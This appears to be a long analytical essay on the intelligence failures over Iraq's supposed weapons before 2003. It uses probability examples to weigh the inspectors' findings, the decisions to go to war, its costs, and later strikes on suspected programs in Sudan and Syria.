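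ElBaradei was more definite that day, reporting in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* no sign of nuclear work in any of the buildings that satellite images showed were new or rebuilt since 1998. Kelley, one of his senior analysts, has since gone further, writing in *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that by early 2003 the team knew "at a very high level of confidence" that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort. The IAEA's official position was more cautious. It still wanted two to three months before giving the Council a credible assurance, and it warned that even this would carry some uncertainty.

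### Sites that the intelligence agencies named

Some of the inspections tested the agencies' information directly. UNMOVIC visited about three dozen sites where American and British intelligence expected weapons, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. The inspectors found something at only three, and none of the finds was a weapon of mass destruction. Blix recalled thinking at the time, "If these tips are the best -- what is the rest?" His accounts of the finds differ slightly. One, published by the IAEA, lists nuclear documents, some missile engines and several empty chemical warheads. In an interview with PBS, he mentioned a dump of conventional ammunition instead of the warheads.

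On 16 January 2003, inspectors took from an Iraqi scientist's home some 2,000 pages of documents, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. A month later, ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) that the documents described work and sites the agency already knew about and seemed to be the scientist's personal files.

Blix also answered Powell's claim that two satellite pictures showed Iraq had cleaned up a munitions depot before an inspection, with decontamination trucks present. Blix pointed out that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that Iraq had declared the site, so Iraq would have expected inspectors to visit. He thought the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Other tips had led his teams to conventional arms, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary munitions around the country.

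An example with invented numbers shows how much three dozen failures should have mattered. Suppose Iraq has weapons and each of 36 independent tips has a one-in-twenty chance of leading inspectors to them. All 36 will then fail about 16 percent of the time. An analyst who was 90 percent sure that the weapons existed should be about 59 percent sure after the 36 failures. If several tips came from the same defector, as many of the reports on mobile laboratories did, they count as fewer than 36 and the analyst's confidence should fall less, but the agencies also had fewer independent reasons to believe in the weapons to begin with.

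Poor tips could also mean that the agencies had kept their better information to themselves. Blix told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. Kelley says the American organizations that had given inspectors excellent intelligence in 1991 were "muzzled" this time, and that other governments supplied far more. The IAEA noticed more useful information coming in toward the end of the inspections, but still called it limited.

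### An empty site as proof of concealment

On 15 January 2003, seven weeks into the inspections, US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld said the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's noncooperation", RFE/RL reported. He said Iraq had designed its programs to continue under inspection and was skilled at denial and deception.

Rumsfeld (2003), in *DoD News Briefing*, also complained that opponents of war would find support in any result. If the inspectors had found something, he argued, opponents would have said that inspections were working and needed more time. He had a point, but his own argument had the same fault, because he suggested that finding nothing might show Iraq's guilt just as a discovery would have.

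The British were more careful. The chairman of their Joint Intelligence Committee, John Scarlett, wrote before the invasion that UNMOVIC's failure to find significant weapons was disappointing but "not wholly unexpected". His committee had warned in October 2002 that Iraq might well keep inspectors from finding conclusive proof. An analyst who predicts that a search will probably fail can reasonably treat the failure as weak evidence, but he should also ask what the inspectors would find if Iraq had no such weapons. Chilcot concluded that the British never examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have them, according to excerpts in Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government*.

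Officials also had a legal argument, which was stronger than their factual one. At the same briefing, Rumsfeld read out Bush's remark that inspectors had no duty to uncover weapons "hidden in a vast country" and were there only to confirm that Iraq had disarmed voluntarily (Department of Defense, *Secretary Rumsfeld quotes President Bush*, 2003). The inspectors agreed that Iraq had to supply the proof. In a March 2003 working document, UNMOVIC (2003) restated the rule that Iraq must declare what it had and provide evidence that inspectors could verify, so Iraq could be in breach of the resolutions even if it had no banned weapons.

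The mistake was to treat Iraq's failure to prove that it had no weapons as proof that it had them. Blix warned the Security Council against this on 14 February. An Iraqi document had left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for, and he said the Council should not conclude from this that Iraq still had the agent, though he did not rule it out.

The inspectors' findings seem to have had little effect in Washington. Kelley says a contact at the American mission in Vienna advised him to stop trying, because "they don't want to hear what you have to say". This is his side of a dispute, told twenty years later, but the CIA did keep its view of the aluminum tubes after ElBaradei had reported on them.

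### How much a failed search should change an opinion

Suppose 1,000 countries look as suspicious as Iraq did, and 900 of them have a secret program. Inspectors search every country and detect 70 percent of the programs, so they find 630 and miss 270. They also find nothing in the 100 countries without a program. Of the 370 countries where they find nothing, 270 have a program, so finding nothing lowers the probability that a country has one from 90 percent to about 73 percent.

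If inspectors would find a real program only 5 percent of the time, then in 900 hypothetical countries with a program they would find 45 programs and miss 855. They would also find nothing in 100 countries without a program, so 855 of the 955 countries where they found nothing would have one. Finding nothing would therefore lower the probability of a program only from 90 percent to about 89.5 percent.

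The general formula, with *p* for the prior and *d* for the chance that the search finds a program that exists, is:

probability after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Chance of finding a real program | Probability after finding nothing, starting from 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 percent | 89.5 percent |
| 30 percent | 86 percent |
| 70 percent | 73 percent |
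| 95 percent | 31 percent |

The result is never above 90 percent, because 1 − *d* can't be larger than 1 − *pd*. The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that the analyst's 90 percent before the search has to be the average of the estimates he might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each is. A discovery would raise his estimate to 100 percent, so finding nothing must lower it to keep the average at 90. An analyst who expects to become more confident whatever the inspectors report should already be more confident.

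Rumsfeld spoke of noncooperation, though, and he may have been right about that. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 45 percent chance that Iraq has weapons and will surrender them, a 45 percent chance that it has them and will hide them, and a 10 percent chance that it has none. If Iraq then surrenders nothing, the first possibility is ruled out, and the other two remain in the proportion of 45 to 10. The probability that Iraq is hiding weapons has risen from 45 percent to about 82 percent. But it is easy to miss that the probability that Iraq has any weapons has fallen from 90 percent to the same 82 percent.

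The chance of detection also depended on what the inspectors were looking for. A uranium enrichment program needs large buildings, special equipment, trained staff and a lot of electricity, and it tends to leave traces that sampling can detect. A few hundred mustard shells can be stored in one bunker among thousands of ordinary ones, and a stock of anthrax would fit in a refrigerator. The four months of searching therefore provided strong evidence against a revived nuclear program but only weak evidence against a small leftover stock. This probably explains much of the difference in tone between ElBaradei and Blix. The evidence against the agencies' chemical and biological claims was somewhere in between, because the agencies had estimated hundreds of tons of agent and active production, which would have been harder to hide than old shells.

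More time would have helped only if the new searches could succeed where the old ones had failed. If a second search was as good as the first, was likely to miss things for unrelated reasons, and also found nothing, it would lower the probability that Iraq had weapons from 73 percent to about 45 percent. Sending the same teams back to the same warehouses would lower it much less. The inspectors mainly planned to use new methods, such as interviewing scientists abroad, checking road traffic and using drones.

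Blix had long suspected that Iraq was hiding anthrax, and in February 2003 he told Blair that he still tended to think it had concealed weapons, though perhaps not many. He did not conclude that there were none until the end of May, as he explained in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment. By then the occupying armies had questioned many Iraqi scientists and officers and offered rewards for tips, but still had no leads. Saddam could no longer punish anyone for talking, so someone would very probably have revealed a real stockpile.

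Someone who believes that Iraq could hide anything from anyone in effect sets *d* at zero. Finding nothing then doesn't change his opinion, which is consistent, but it means that no inspection can count against the claim. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission said that analysts had built a theory about the tubes that "almost could not be disproved". An analyst who takes this view has to justify his 90 percent entirely with other evidence. For Iraq, that evidence was the tubes, the trucks and Curveball, and inspectors could check parts of all three.

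The agencies' own claims also made perfect concealment hard to believe. They thought that satellites had spotted Iraq's chemical shipments and that several informants had revealed its germ program. If the programs were that poorly hidden, a hundred inspectors with helicopters and no need for permission should have been able to find them.

### What still counted against Iraq

Iraq had deceived inspectors on a large scale before, hiding its biological weapons program for four years while UNSCOM was in the country. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed, and that for years neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had made a significant find of weapons. This could mean that there was little left to find or that the inspectors weren't good at finding hidden weapons, and Blix did not claim to know which.

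The inspectors missed things in 2003. The former head of the centrifuge program still had blueprints hidden at home, which they never found. Most of the scientists they asked for a private interview refused, or insisted on a tape recorder or an official in the room. Iraq had also illegally imported 380 missile engines. It cooperated while an army was assembling on its border, and both Blix and ElBaradei thought outside pressure might explain the cooperation. If so, Iraq could have stopped cooperating once the threat passed.

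ElBaradei told the Security Council that, in the IAEA's experience, intrusive inspectors could judge whether a state had a nuclear weapons program even without its full cooperation. This argument was more convincing for nuclear weapons than it would have been for biological weapons.

The strongest evidence against Iraq was that it could not prove it had destroyed its old weapons. South Africa, which had also given up a secret nuclear weapons program, had satisfied the IAEA after two years of wholehearted cooperation. Blix found it hard to believe that Iraq, with its highly developed bureaucracy, had no better records. When the Iraqis gave him the names of 83 people who had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991, he reasoned that they must also have a record of the quantities destroyed.

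Unlike the failure to find weapons, Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed could properly make an analyst more suspicious. How much more depended on how likely an innocent Iraq was to lack convincing proof. The analyst who was 73 percent sure of Iraq's guilt after the search might assume that a guilty Iraq could never produce such proof. He should then become about 93 percent sure if an innocent Iraq would lack it one time in five, but only about 77 percent sure if an innocent Iraq would lack it four times in five. He therefore had to judge whether a state that had disarmed might behave as Iraq did, and captured records and later research suggest that it might.

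### The cheater's dilemma

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, has studied Iraqi sources on these years. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes a government that could not get the sanctions lifted either by confessing or by continuing to deny. The trap closed in stages:

1. In April 1991 Iraq declares part of its arsenal and hides the rest.
2. The inspectors prove tougher than Iraq expected. That summer it secretly destroys most of what it has hidden, in a hurry and without proper records.
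3. It now has few banned weapons left, but to prove this it would have to admit that its declaration was false.
4. When it does admit something, as it did after Husayn Kamil defected in 1995, the admission shows that it lied before. The inspectors trust it less and ask what else it is holding back.
5. When it admits nothing, the gaps in its accounts remain, and so do the sanctions.

By 2003 even honest efforts could not get Iraq out of this position. It said it had destroyed and buried 157 bombs built to carry biological agents, and in February and March it dug up the site while inspectors watched. These excavations and UNSCOM's earlier digging accounted for 128 of the bombs. The liquid in two bombs tested positive for anthrax. These findings supported Iraq's account, as the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) acknowledges, but they could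 not show how many bombs Iraq had originally made or how much agent it had produced. Iraq also offered to measure the anthrax it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that this was possible.

Saddam did not fully control what his officials disclosed. Braut-Hegghammer describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person giving orders (the principal) depends on people (the agents) who know more than he does and have their own interests to protect. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*. An abstract of Braut-Hegghammer's talk at the University of Oxford notes that they also argued among themselves about what to disclose and what to deny.

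An order to cooperate might fail in such a state for several reasons. A scientist who had kept forbidden papers at home could obey only by admitting he had them, and he could not be sure whether the inspectors or Saddam's security services would punish him first. An official who had told his superiors that his files were clean would have to admit that they weren't. Managers in Saddam's industries were used to telling their superiors what they wanted to hear, as the rocket engineers did when they tightened their specifications to look busy. Saddam could therefore order people to tell the truth and still not get it, which looked from outside Iraq like a policy of concealment.

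Saddam had reason to leave some doubt about his weapons, because he wanted to deter Iran and feared his own population. Journalists who studied captured documents and interviews reported in 2006 that he had considered unrest inside Iraq his greatest threat, ahead of an American invasion. He had used poison gas on Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, so publicly proving that he had none left might have encouraged rebels as well as Iran.

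The claim that Saddam was bluffing deserves caution because it comes largely from Saddam himself, after his capture, when it made him look like a strategist rather than a man who had lost control of events. Iraq publicly denied throughout that it had weapons of mass destruction, and in the regime's last months it was destroying missiles it could have used against an invader. Fear of Iran and of rebellion may explain why Saddam never made the complete and humiliating disclosure that South Africa had made, but the missing records and the habits of his officials explain more of what the inspectors saw.

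Saddam's secrecy misled Iraqis as well. The Iraq Survey Group reported that some of his generals were surprised to learn, late in 2002, that they would have no weapons of mass destruction to use against an invasion. Before then, an American spy among those generals might have sincerely reported that Iraq had them.

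## Whether accurate estimates would have prevented the war

In October 2002 the American agencies had enough information to tell the president and Congress candidly that Iraq had probably kept some old weapons and that there was little reliable evidence of new ones. They did not have enough to conclude, correctly, that Iraq had no stockpiles and no programs. People who ask whether better intelligence would have stopped the war usually have in mind an estimate that reached that conclusion.

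The answer also depends on the decision-maker, because Bush, Congress and the British government all had a say in the war and relied on the weapons claim to different degrees.

### When Bush made up his mind

Planning for the invasion was well advanced by the time the agencies wrote their estimate. The dates below come from *Was There Even a Decision?* (Prados and Ames, 2010), which draws on declassified records, memoirs and British testimony to the Chilcot inquiry.

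- 28 December 2001: General Tommy Franks, the American commander for the Middle East, presents Bush with a concept for an invasion.
- February 2002: Bush authorizes covert operations against Iraq.
- 5 April: He tells a television interviewer, "I made up my mind that Saddam needs to go."
- 30 June: He orders the military to deploy forces to the Persian Gulf in readiness to invade. The Pentagon sets aside $750 million for bases.
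- Early July: Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, tells Condoleezza Rice he is worried that Iraq will dominate foreign policy. She replies that the president has made up his mind.
- August: The CIA studies what the occupations of Germany and Japan might imply for Iraq.

None of these is an order to attack, and armies plan for many wars that never happen. Danner (2005), in *The Secret Way to War*, argues that the minutes of Blair's 23 July meeting confirm that Bush had decided by then at the latest. The minutes are less conclusive. In PBS's *Text of Downing Street Memo*, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, thinks it clear that Bush has decided on military action but not on its timing, while the defence secretary thinks the Americans have taken no decisions. Blair's foreign policy adviser testified that Bush had conceded in April that he would adjust his thinking if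 Saddam let inspectors in. Historians still disagree about whether the diplomacy of the following autumn and winter was a real attempt to avoid war or a way to legitimize a decision Bush had already made.

Prados and Ames found no sign in the declassified records that senior officials had seriously considered an alternative to war. They think it possible that nobody ever formally decided to go to war, and that officials ordered contingency plans and then carried them out. Robert Draper's 2020 book *To Start a War* supports this. According to a review quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Draper shows that there was "no 'process' of any kind" at any stage. If officials never met to weigh the war, a better estimate could not have changed the outcome of such a meeting.

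The Bush administration may have decided on war before the October 2002 estimate, but the agencies had already believed in some form since the 1990s that Iraq had banned weapons. An accurate account in 2001 might therefore have mattered much more than one delivered in October 2002.

### The president

How Bush would have reacted to accurate estimates depends on why he wanted the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. The security school, which includes Melvyn Leffler, thinks Bush mainly wanted to protect the country from the combined threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorism. The hegemony school thinks he mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Ahsan Butt, who belongs to the hegemony school, regards the weapons as a pretext. On his view, no estimate would have changed Bush's mind, although an honest one would have made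 it harder to win support for the war.

If the security school is right, a correct estimate would have removed Bush's main reason for war, provided he believed it. He might well have doubted it, because it would have come from the intelligence agencies. The Yale political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) that the attacks of 11 September undermined the administration's trust in those agencies' ability to detect threats in time.

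A candid estimate would probably have had little effect on Bush. *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) quotes Paul Pillar as saying that the agencies' 2001 statement on worldwide threats did not mention Iraqi nuclear weapons or stockpiles of other weapons of mass destruction. Bush was looking at an invasion concept by the end of that year. Pillar also writes that neither Bush nor Rice read the whole October 2002 estimate at the time. In June 2002 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that "absolute proof cannot be a precondition for action", so the administration already had a reply to anyone who pointed out that the evidence was thin. When the IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no revived nuclear program, Bush did not change course, although by then he had an army waiting in Kuwait.

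### Congress

The administration acted as if it needed the weapons claim to win support at home. According to the National Security Archive, officials were determined to exploit the propaganda value of the aluminum tubes before anyone had made even a preliminary finding about their purpose. Levy, a scholar of preventive war, writes that American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a primary rationale for the war. In an article summarized in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2010), Robert Jervis argues more generally that the public trusts the intelligence agencies' judgments, so presidents need their backing to sell a policy.

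Congress authorized the use of force in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Democrats cast 81 of the yes votes in the House and 29 in the Senate. If they had all voted no, the resolution would still have passed the House, 215 to 214, but failed in the Senate, 48 to 52. Forty-one senators, 18 more than voted no, could also have prevented a final vote by refusing to end debate.

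A candid classified estimate would not have switched that many votes by itself, because by Pillar's account only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at the existing one before they voted. A candid public paper would have mattered more. Members who were uneasy about the war could have cited the Energy Department's dissent on the tubes, which the CIA's public paper mentioned without naming the department.

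Even so, many senators would probably have voted yes. In a later reply to critics, Debs and Monteiro point out that support for the war was broad and that scholars still argued ten years later about whether Al Gore would have invaded as president. In their view, it was enough that nobody could rule the weapons out. A paper candid about the uncertainty would probably have narrowed the vote without reversing it. If a correct estimate had been public, it is hard to see how Bush could have won the Senate vote.

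### Britain

Blair needed the weapons as a legal basis for war. In March 2002 British officials advised that no legal authority for an invasion existed. The attorney general told the July meeting that a desire for regime change, self-defense and humanitarian intervention could not justify military action in this case. Only the Security Council could authorize it, and its resolutions on Iraq concerned disarmament. According to SourceWatch's *The leaked Cabinet Office briefing paper, July 21, 2002*, officials advised that it was "necessary to create the conditions" that would make an attack legal. They thought Britain needed those conditions even if it didn't take part, because American forces would use British bases.

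At the same meeting, Straw called the case thin because Saddam was not threatening his neighbors and had less WMD capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. He proposed an ultimatum on inspections, partly because it would help justify the war legally. Even with a correct estimate, a lawyer might have built a case on Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed, but Blair could hardly have won Parliament's support with that argument. On 18 March 2003, 217 members of the Commons, 139 of them from his own party, voted for an amendment stating that the case for war had not yet been established. It failed by 179 votes, so 90 members would have had to change sides for it to pass.

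Britain was therefore the most likely of the three to refuse if the estimates had been accurate, but its refusal might not have stopped the invasion. At the July meeting, British planners understood that the Americans considered British bases on Diego Garcia and Cyprus critical. But in March Vice President Cheney had told Blair that a coalition "would be nice" though "not essential". Washington could probably have changed its plan, though with a delay and a harder argument to make at home.

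### When a strike pays

Rumsfeld's remark about proof raises a question that a government can put into numbers. How sure does it have to be before it attacks?

Let *p* be the probability that the program exists, *s* the chance that a strike ends it, *L* the expected loss if the program exists and nobody stops it, and *C* the cost of striking. A government that does nothing faces an expected loss of *pL*. One that strikes pays *C* whatever it finds, and still faces the loss if the program exists and survives, which adds *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Striking is the cheaper choice if

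*C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*sL*).

The table assumes a cost of $200 billion and an 80 percent chance of success. The losses are invented. The last column is for an official who starts out 90 percent sure that a program exists and falls to 31 percent after a search finds nothing. The search would have found a real program 95 times in 100.

| Loss if the program is left alone | Probability needed to justify a strike | Does the failed search change the decision? |
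|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 50 percent | Yes |
| $2.5 trillion | 10 percent | No |
| $25 trillion | 1 percent | No |
| $250 trillion | 0.1 percent | No |

If the official puts the loss at $25 trillion, a search that finds nothing could bring his estimate below the threshold for striking only if such a search would find a real program about 999 times in 1,000. No inspectorate could promise that in a country the size of Iraq. The official is still reasoning consistently, but nothing that inspectors or analysts are likely to learn would change his decision.

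Cheney reportedly accepted this conclusion. The journalist Ron Suskind wrote in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that the vice president had called for treating a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Debs and Monteiro describe the invasion of Iraq as the model application of this doctrine. Rice made a milder version of the argument in a September 2002 CNN interview, quoted in Mic's *The CIA Just Released the Documents That George W. Bush Used*. She said there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Saddam could get a nuclear weapon, but "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, notes that what Bush and his allies said was well within the tradition of national security argument, on the left as well as the right.

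Acting on a one percent chance can be rational, but treating that chance as a certainty is a worse rule. If a $25 trillion loss has a one percent chance of happening, the strike in the table is worth at most $200 billion. An official who sets *p* to 100 percent would pay up to $20 trillion for the same strike.

Most of the argument is about *L*, because *L* has to include the chance that the weapon would hurt anyone. If a nuclear attack on an American city would cost $25 trillion, but an Iraqi program had only a one percent chance of leading to one, *L* is $250 billion. The strike would then break even only if the program certainly existed. The agencies had told Bush that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States or arm terrorists unless American forces invaded Iraq. If an invasion makes the catastrophe more likely, *s* can fall below zero, and then no value of *p* justifies the attack,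 however large *L* is.

The formula also compares striking only with doing nothing. In early 2003 the alternative was continued inspections, which would have reduced the expected loss with very few drawbacks and so raised the probability needed to justify a war.

### Models of a mistaken war

Political scientists have asked whether two rational governments could have gone to war over weapons that did not exist. They start from bargaining theory, in which war is a puzzle because it destroys some of what the two sides could have divided peacefully. War can still happen if one side is badly informed about the other, or if a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

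In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro model a decision that earlier models left out, which is whether the suspected state invests in new weapons that take time to develop. If its rival can see any such investment, the threat of attack deters the state from investing and peace holds, however dangerous the weapons would be. If the state might finish the weapons in secret, it is tempted to try, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

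Game Theory 101's *Why did the Iraq War happen?* calls this a guessing game, and its simplest form yields the strike formula again. The suspect would build if the rival never attacked without proof, but would gain little by building if the rival always attacked, and those attacks would be wasted. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable, and the suspect builds just often enough to leave the rival indifferent between attacking and waiting. When the rival has no evidence, that frequency is *C*/(*sL*). At a threshold of 10 percent, nine attacks in ten hit a state that has no program. Real governments have some evidence and should do better, but a low cost relative to the danger makes a preventive war both look more attractive and more likely to be a mistake. Debs and Monteiro draw this conclusion about Iraq.

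The model offers an explanation of why the United States attacked when it did, and why it attacked Iraq rather than North Korea. The attacks of 11 September made officials less confident of detecting a weapons program in time and more afraid of what would follow if they missed one. North Korea had a real program, but it could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so *C*, the expected harm from fighting a preventive war, was much higher there.

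David Lake had already argued in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) that bargaining theory could not account for the war. He blamed false beliefs that each government had persuaded itself of, including the Bush administration's conviction that Saddam was uniquely evil. Replying to Debs and Monteiro on Duck of Minerva in 2013, he objected that a model of uncertainty did not fit the case because administration officials were all absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. He thought an explanation of the war had to show why they held a false belief so firmly, and why Saddam did not give in when war was almost certain.

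Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not sure Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They accept that the administration had biases, but think the war could have happened without those biases. Rumsfeld and Rice's remarks give this view some support, since officials who were certain would have had little need to argue that uncertainty is no reason to wait. But the two may have been answering other people's doubts.

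Both sides of this dispute give reason to doubt that accurate estimates would have prevented the war. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a candid estimate would have confirmed the uncertainty that made officials want to act. If Lake is right, officials held a conviction that did not come from the agencies, and a candid estimate would have had to overcome it.

Another contributor to Duck of Minerva suggests how the war might have been avoided without certainty on either side. Inspections keep a state from using the cheapest sites to build a weapon. Building one elsewhere costs more, so the state is easier to buy off and its promise not to build becomes credible. A government could therefore benefit from inspections even if they never settled whether Iraq had weapons.

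A critic in Washington Monthly objects that Debs and Monteiro oppose a strike on Iran's nuclear sites as too costly, yet their model treats the cost of invading and occupying a whole country as acceptable. Nothing above resolves this objection. One possible answer is that the Americans could not bomb Iraqi factories they had failed to find, so only an invasion had a high value of *s*. That does not explain why anyone expected an invasion to cost little.

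### What the war cost

Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, suggested in September 2002 that a war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. That December, the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, estimated $50 billion to $60 billion. Neta Crawford, writing for Brown University's Costs of War project in March 2023, estimated that the United States had by then spent about $1.8 trillion, and that veterans' care up to 2050 would bring the total to about $2.9 trillion. Her figures include the later campaign in Syria, but that campaign and inflation each account for only a small part of the gap.

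The Costs of War project estimates that violence killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq from the invasion to March 2023, most of them civilians. About 4,500 American and 179 British service members died in the war that ended in 2011. Counts of violent deaths leave out people who died because hospitals and water supplies had collapsed. Amy Hagopian and colleagues tried to include them in a household survey published in *PLOS Medicine* in 2013. They estimated about 405,000 excess deaths by the middle of 2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000. Because the range is so wide, the survey is better evidence that there were many indirect deaths than it is for any particular number.

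Some people had forecast a long and expensive war. At a State Department meeting in February 2002, American diplomats in the Middle East worried that it would last at least five years and that an insurgency would begin within two, according to Prados and Ames. The economist William Nordhaus calculated late in 2002 that the war could cost from $99 billion to $1.9 trillion over a decade, depending on how the occupation went. Medact, a British health charity, warned that between 48,000 and 260,000 people might die during the fighting and the three months after it. The invasion killed far fewer, and most of the deaths came in the years of insurgency and civil war.

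In *War and Chance*, Friedman lists the overestimate of Iraq's weapons and the failure to appreciate the dangers of regime change as separate errors. The second may have been easier to avoid. Lake suspects that the administration deliberately left out the cost of governing Iraq because a realistic figure would have lost it public support. In a comment on Lake's post, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders offered the more innocent explanation that Bush disdained nation-building and never intended to do any, so he did not count it. She thought Gore might have stayed out of Iraq because he would have considered rebuilding the country part of the war and found the total too expensive.

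A better forecast of the cost would have changed the strike calculation a great deal. If the war costs $2.9 trillion instead of $200 billion, a government facing a loss of $25 trillion has to be 14.5 percent sure that the weapons program exists, instead of 1 percent. If the loss is $2.5 trillion, the war costs more than the loss it would prevent, even if the program certainly exists. Officials could have seen the risk without foreseeing the full cost. A one-in-four chance of Nordhaus's worst case and a three-in-four chance of his best case give an expected cost of about $550 billion. Cheney's doctrine required the government to take a one percent chance of catastrophe seriously, but the administration applied it only to the danger of leaving Saddam in power.

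## Strikes on suspected programs in Sudan, Syria and Iran

The invasion of Iraq followed a wrong estimate. Governments have also attacked suspected weapons programs based on estimates that proved right, and when their own intelligence agencies saw less danger than the governments claimed. American and Israeli decisions about Sudan in 1998, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026 include examples of each.

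### The factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later President Bill Clinton ordered cruise missile strikes on al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan and on Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a watchman. Clinton's officials called the attack self-defense. They said the factory was involved in making VX nerve agent and had links to Osama bin Laden.

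The chemical evidence was a single soil sample, which an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory in December 1997. An American laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Officials said at first that EMPTA had no commercial use, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons thought it might have some. Critics suggested that the laboratory could have mistaken a pesticide residue for EMPTA. Even a correct result would have shown only that the chemical had been near the factory, not that anyone had made it inside.

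The agencies wrote no formal estimate with a stated level of confidence, but officials expressed no doubt in public. James Risen of the New York Times reported in 1999 that CIA analysts had asked for more soil samples in July 1998, and that the State Department's intelligence bureau had thought the case weak. George Tenet had told the president's advisers that the link to bin Laden was indirect.

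A second sample could have changed the estimate substantially. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the factory handles the chemical. The test detects the chemical 90 percent of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 5 percent of the time when it is absent. One positive result raises the probability to about 67 percent. If the two tests don't share a source of error, a second positive raises it to 97 percent, and a negative second result lowers it to 17 percent.

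Evidence that emerged later mostly counted against the American claim. The factory had been making medicines for people and animals. Its owner, Salah Idris, had bought it in March 1998, after the agent took the sample, and American officials learned this only after the strike. They froze his bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 when he sued. A chemist found no EMPTA at the ruins, but he was working for Idris's lawyers and months had passed since the strike. Sudan asked the UN to investigate, but the United States opposed the request.

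The commission on the attacks of 11 September reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of the Al-Shifa factory, but Clinton and his advisers told the commission that they had been right. William Cohen, the defense secretary in 1998, cited the fact that the factory's manager had visited the head of Iraq's VX program. The factory also had a contract to sell Iraq veterinary medicine, so contact with Iraqis proved little. The CIA's claim was probably wrong, but nobody can be sure without an inspection.

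Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, recalled asking what the administration would say if it spared the factory and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. This is the reasoning behind the threshold formula, in which a large enough possible loss justifies a strike on weak evidence. But Berger's question left out the chance of destroying a medicine factory in a poor country. The German ambassador to Sudan at the time later guessed that the resulting shortages had killed tens of thousands of people, though nobody has counted the deaths.

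### The rules adopted after 2004

Congress passed an intelligence reform law in December 2004. It created a director of national intelligence to take over the CIA director's role as head of the intelligence agencies. It also required the new director to ensure that analysts considered alternative explanations, and to appoint someone to guard against politicization.

The agencies also changed how they wrote estimates. The heads of the main collecting agencies now had to submit formal reviews of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgments, a rule that addressed the failure to check Curveball. In June 2007 the director issued a directive on analytic standards that required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and say when a judgment had changed.

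Estimates also began to include a box explaining likelihood and confidence, two terms that readers easily confuse. Likelihood is how probable the analysts think something is. In a 2015 version of the directive, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are, and low confidence means the information is scant, questionable or fragmented. An analyst can therefore think something is very likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

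The November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program followed these rules. The agencies had high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons program in the autumn of 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They also set out how these judgments differed from those of 2005, when they had high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. The IAEA's later findings largely supported the 2007 judgments. It concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated weapons work had taken place before the end of 2003, and it had no credible sign of any such work after 2009.

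The estimate's wording still misled many readers, a kind of mistake that rules about sources and confidence could not prevent. The agencies had used "nuclear weapons program" to mean warhead design and secret uranium work, and explained this in a footnote. Iran was still openly enriching uranium and building missiles. In FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a senior intelligence official blamed an "unfortunate choice of words" and said the agencies had written for expert readers because they had not planned to publish the key judgments.

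### The reactor in the Syrian desert

American intelligence had noticed contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear organizations by 2001 and traced them back to about 1997. By 2005 it had indications of a joint project in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite pictures of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar. They could not tell what it was for because it had no visible cooling system, ventilation or large electricity supply.

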